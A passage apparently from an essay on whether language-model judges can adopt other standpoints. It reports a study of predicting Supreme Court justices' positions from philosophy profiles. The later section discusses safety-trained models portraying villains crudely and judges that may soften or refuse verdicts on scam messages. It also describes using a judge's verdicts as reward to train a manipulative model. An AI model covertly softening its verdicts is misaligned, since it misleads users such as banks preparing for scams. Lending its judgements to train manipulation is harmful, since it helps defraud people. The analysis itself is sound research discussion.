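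Zheng, Lee and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, 2026) tested something close to full adoption of another standpoint on a hard task. They asked ten recent models to predict how a US Supreme Court justice would answer the main legal question in a case, given only a profile of the justice's legal philosophy. The prompt left out the justice's name and whether the justice had sided with the Court.

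The profile had 14 dimensions, such as whether judges should follow a law's text or its purpose, and whether they should apply rules strictly or consider consequences. Models had built it from opinions the justice had written before the case in question. They scored each opinion −1, 0 or +1 on each dimension, and the profile gave the average of the non-zero scores. In a separate test of this scoring, three law-trained annotators agreed with one another 69 per cent of the time, and the models agreed with them nearly as often.

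The prediction test used 110 cases that each had one opinion of the Court, which gives the majority's ruling, and one dissent, which answers the question the opposite way. For each case, the models had to predict the author of the Court's opinion and the author of the dissent. Without a profile, the two prompts are identical, so a model that gives the same answer to both gets exactly one right. Accuracy without a profile is therefore 50 per cent by construction. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions:

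| Model | Authors of the Court's opinion | Authors of dissents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 89.1 | 53.3 | 71.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 80.0 | 57.0 | 68.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5 | 48.8 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.2 | 35.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 82.7 | 20.3 | 51.5 |
| Average of all ten | 82.9 | 40.6 | 61.7 |
| Average without a profile | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.0 |

The bottom row is a real example of agreement without adoption. With no information about the justices, the models were right 90.9 per cent of the time about those who wrote for the Court. Adding the profile lowered that accuracy by 7.9 points but raised accuracy on dissents by 31.4 points, so the profile helped overall. A test without the dissents would have suggested that it made the models worse. A meaningless profile that only made the models less sure of their usual answer would have left overall accuracy at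 50 per cent.

The models still fell far short of adopting the justices' standpoints. With a profile, they gave the Court's answer 82.9 per cent of the time for justices who had written for the Court and 59.4 per cent of the time for justices who had dissented, a difference of 23.5 points. If they had predicted every justice correctly, the two rates would have been 100 and 0 per cent.

It is less clear what held the models back. Zheng, Lee and colleagues think that, without a profile, the models mostly recalled the Court's actual ruling, even though the prompt told them not to use it. Always giving the more common of the two answers would have matched the ruling only 57 per cent of the time. If this explanation is right, the models failed to set aside a remembered fact when asked to take the justice's standpoint, which isn't evidence that an assistant's trained values influenced the predictions.

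Missing information probably matters too. Fourteen numbers can't capture everything a justice would consider in a particular case, and two justices with similar profiles may still disagree. The study didn't measure how well lawyers would do with the same profiles, so we can't tell how close 71 per cent is to the best achievable result.

A justice's views may also change. The team tried giving recent opinions more weight, halving an opinion's influence every five years. The average gain over having no profile rose only from 11.7 to 11.9 points, which is within the variation between runs. Using only the most recent opinion that took a side on each dimension reduced the gain to 8.8 points, so in this test a long record was a better guide than the latest evidence.

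The profiles contained more than political allegiance. When the team removed the most political dimension, American conservatism versus liberalism, the gain was still 10.1 points. The other dimensions may convey some of the same information, though, since a justice's politics and approach to interpretation often go together.

Some of the gain may come from the model recognising a justice from the profile and recalling how that person voted, since most of these justices are famous. Zheng, Lee and colleagues suggest testing unfamiliar cases and altered profiles. A model could not recall a ruling in an invented case, and reversing a profile would show whether its predictions follow the stated philosophy.

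### Cruel and dangerous standpoints

Models seem to have particular trouble adopting immoral standpoints. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) had models play characters at four moral levels, from paragons to villains, and their portrayals became steadily less faithful as the characters became less moral. Deceitful and manipulative characters were among the hardest, and the models often replaced subtle malice with crude aggression. The paper attributes this to a conflict with safety training. It tested acting rather than judging, but a judge with the same weakness might predict that a con artist would send a threatening message when a real one would send a friendly one.

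That mistake could harm the people whom safety training is supposed to protect. For example, a bank may ask the judge which of two scam messages criminals are more likely to use. If the judge portrays criminals as cruder than they are, the bank will prepare for the wrong message. Novelists and historians also have reason to want an accurate picture of cruel people.

An accurate judge of manipulation can also help someone produce it. A person could have the judge repeatedly choose the message a con artist would prefer, then use those verdicts as reward to train another model. Some of a judge's resistance to adopting another standpoint may therefore have been built in deliberately, as Alloula and colleagues suggested about safety judges. Dierking and colleagues likewise note that post-training is meant to make undesirable behaviour rare, and that it does so partly by narrowing the model.

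Blocking a model from acting as a con artist, while still letting it recognise what one would choose, is useful in an assistant that writes messages. It protects much less in a judge, because the judge only chooses between existing texts. If it correctly identifies the more manipulative message, anyone can use that answer as reward, whether or not the judge was playing a con artist.

The purpose and scale of the request are therefore better grounds for a restriction than the standpoint alone. A bank asking about two known scams poses less risk than an unknown user asking for thousands of verdicts on newly written ones. Broad resistance also makes harmless standpoints harder to adopt. Dierking and colleagues warn that the pressure that makes bad behaviour rare can suppress legitimate alternatives, and a judge trained to be gentle may treat a blunt author as unkind.

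A judge that won't represent a standpoint should refuse openly so that the bank can look for another source. A softened verdict presented as the criminal's own would mislead the bank.
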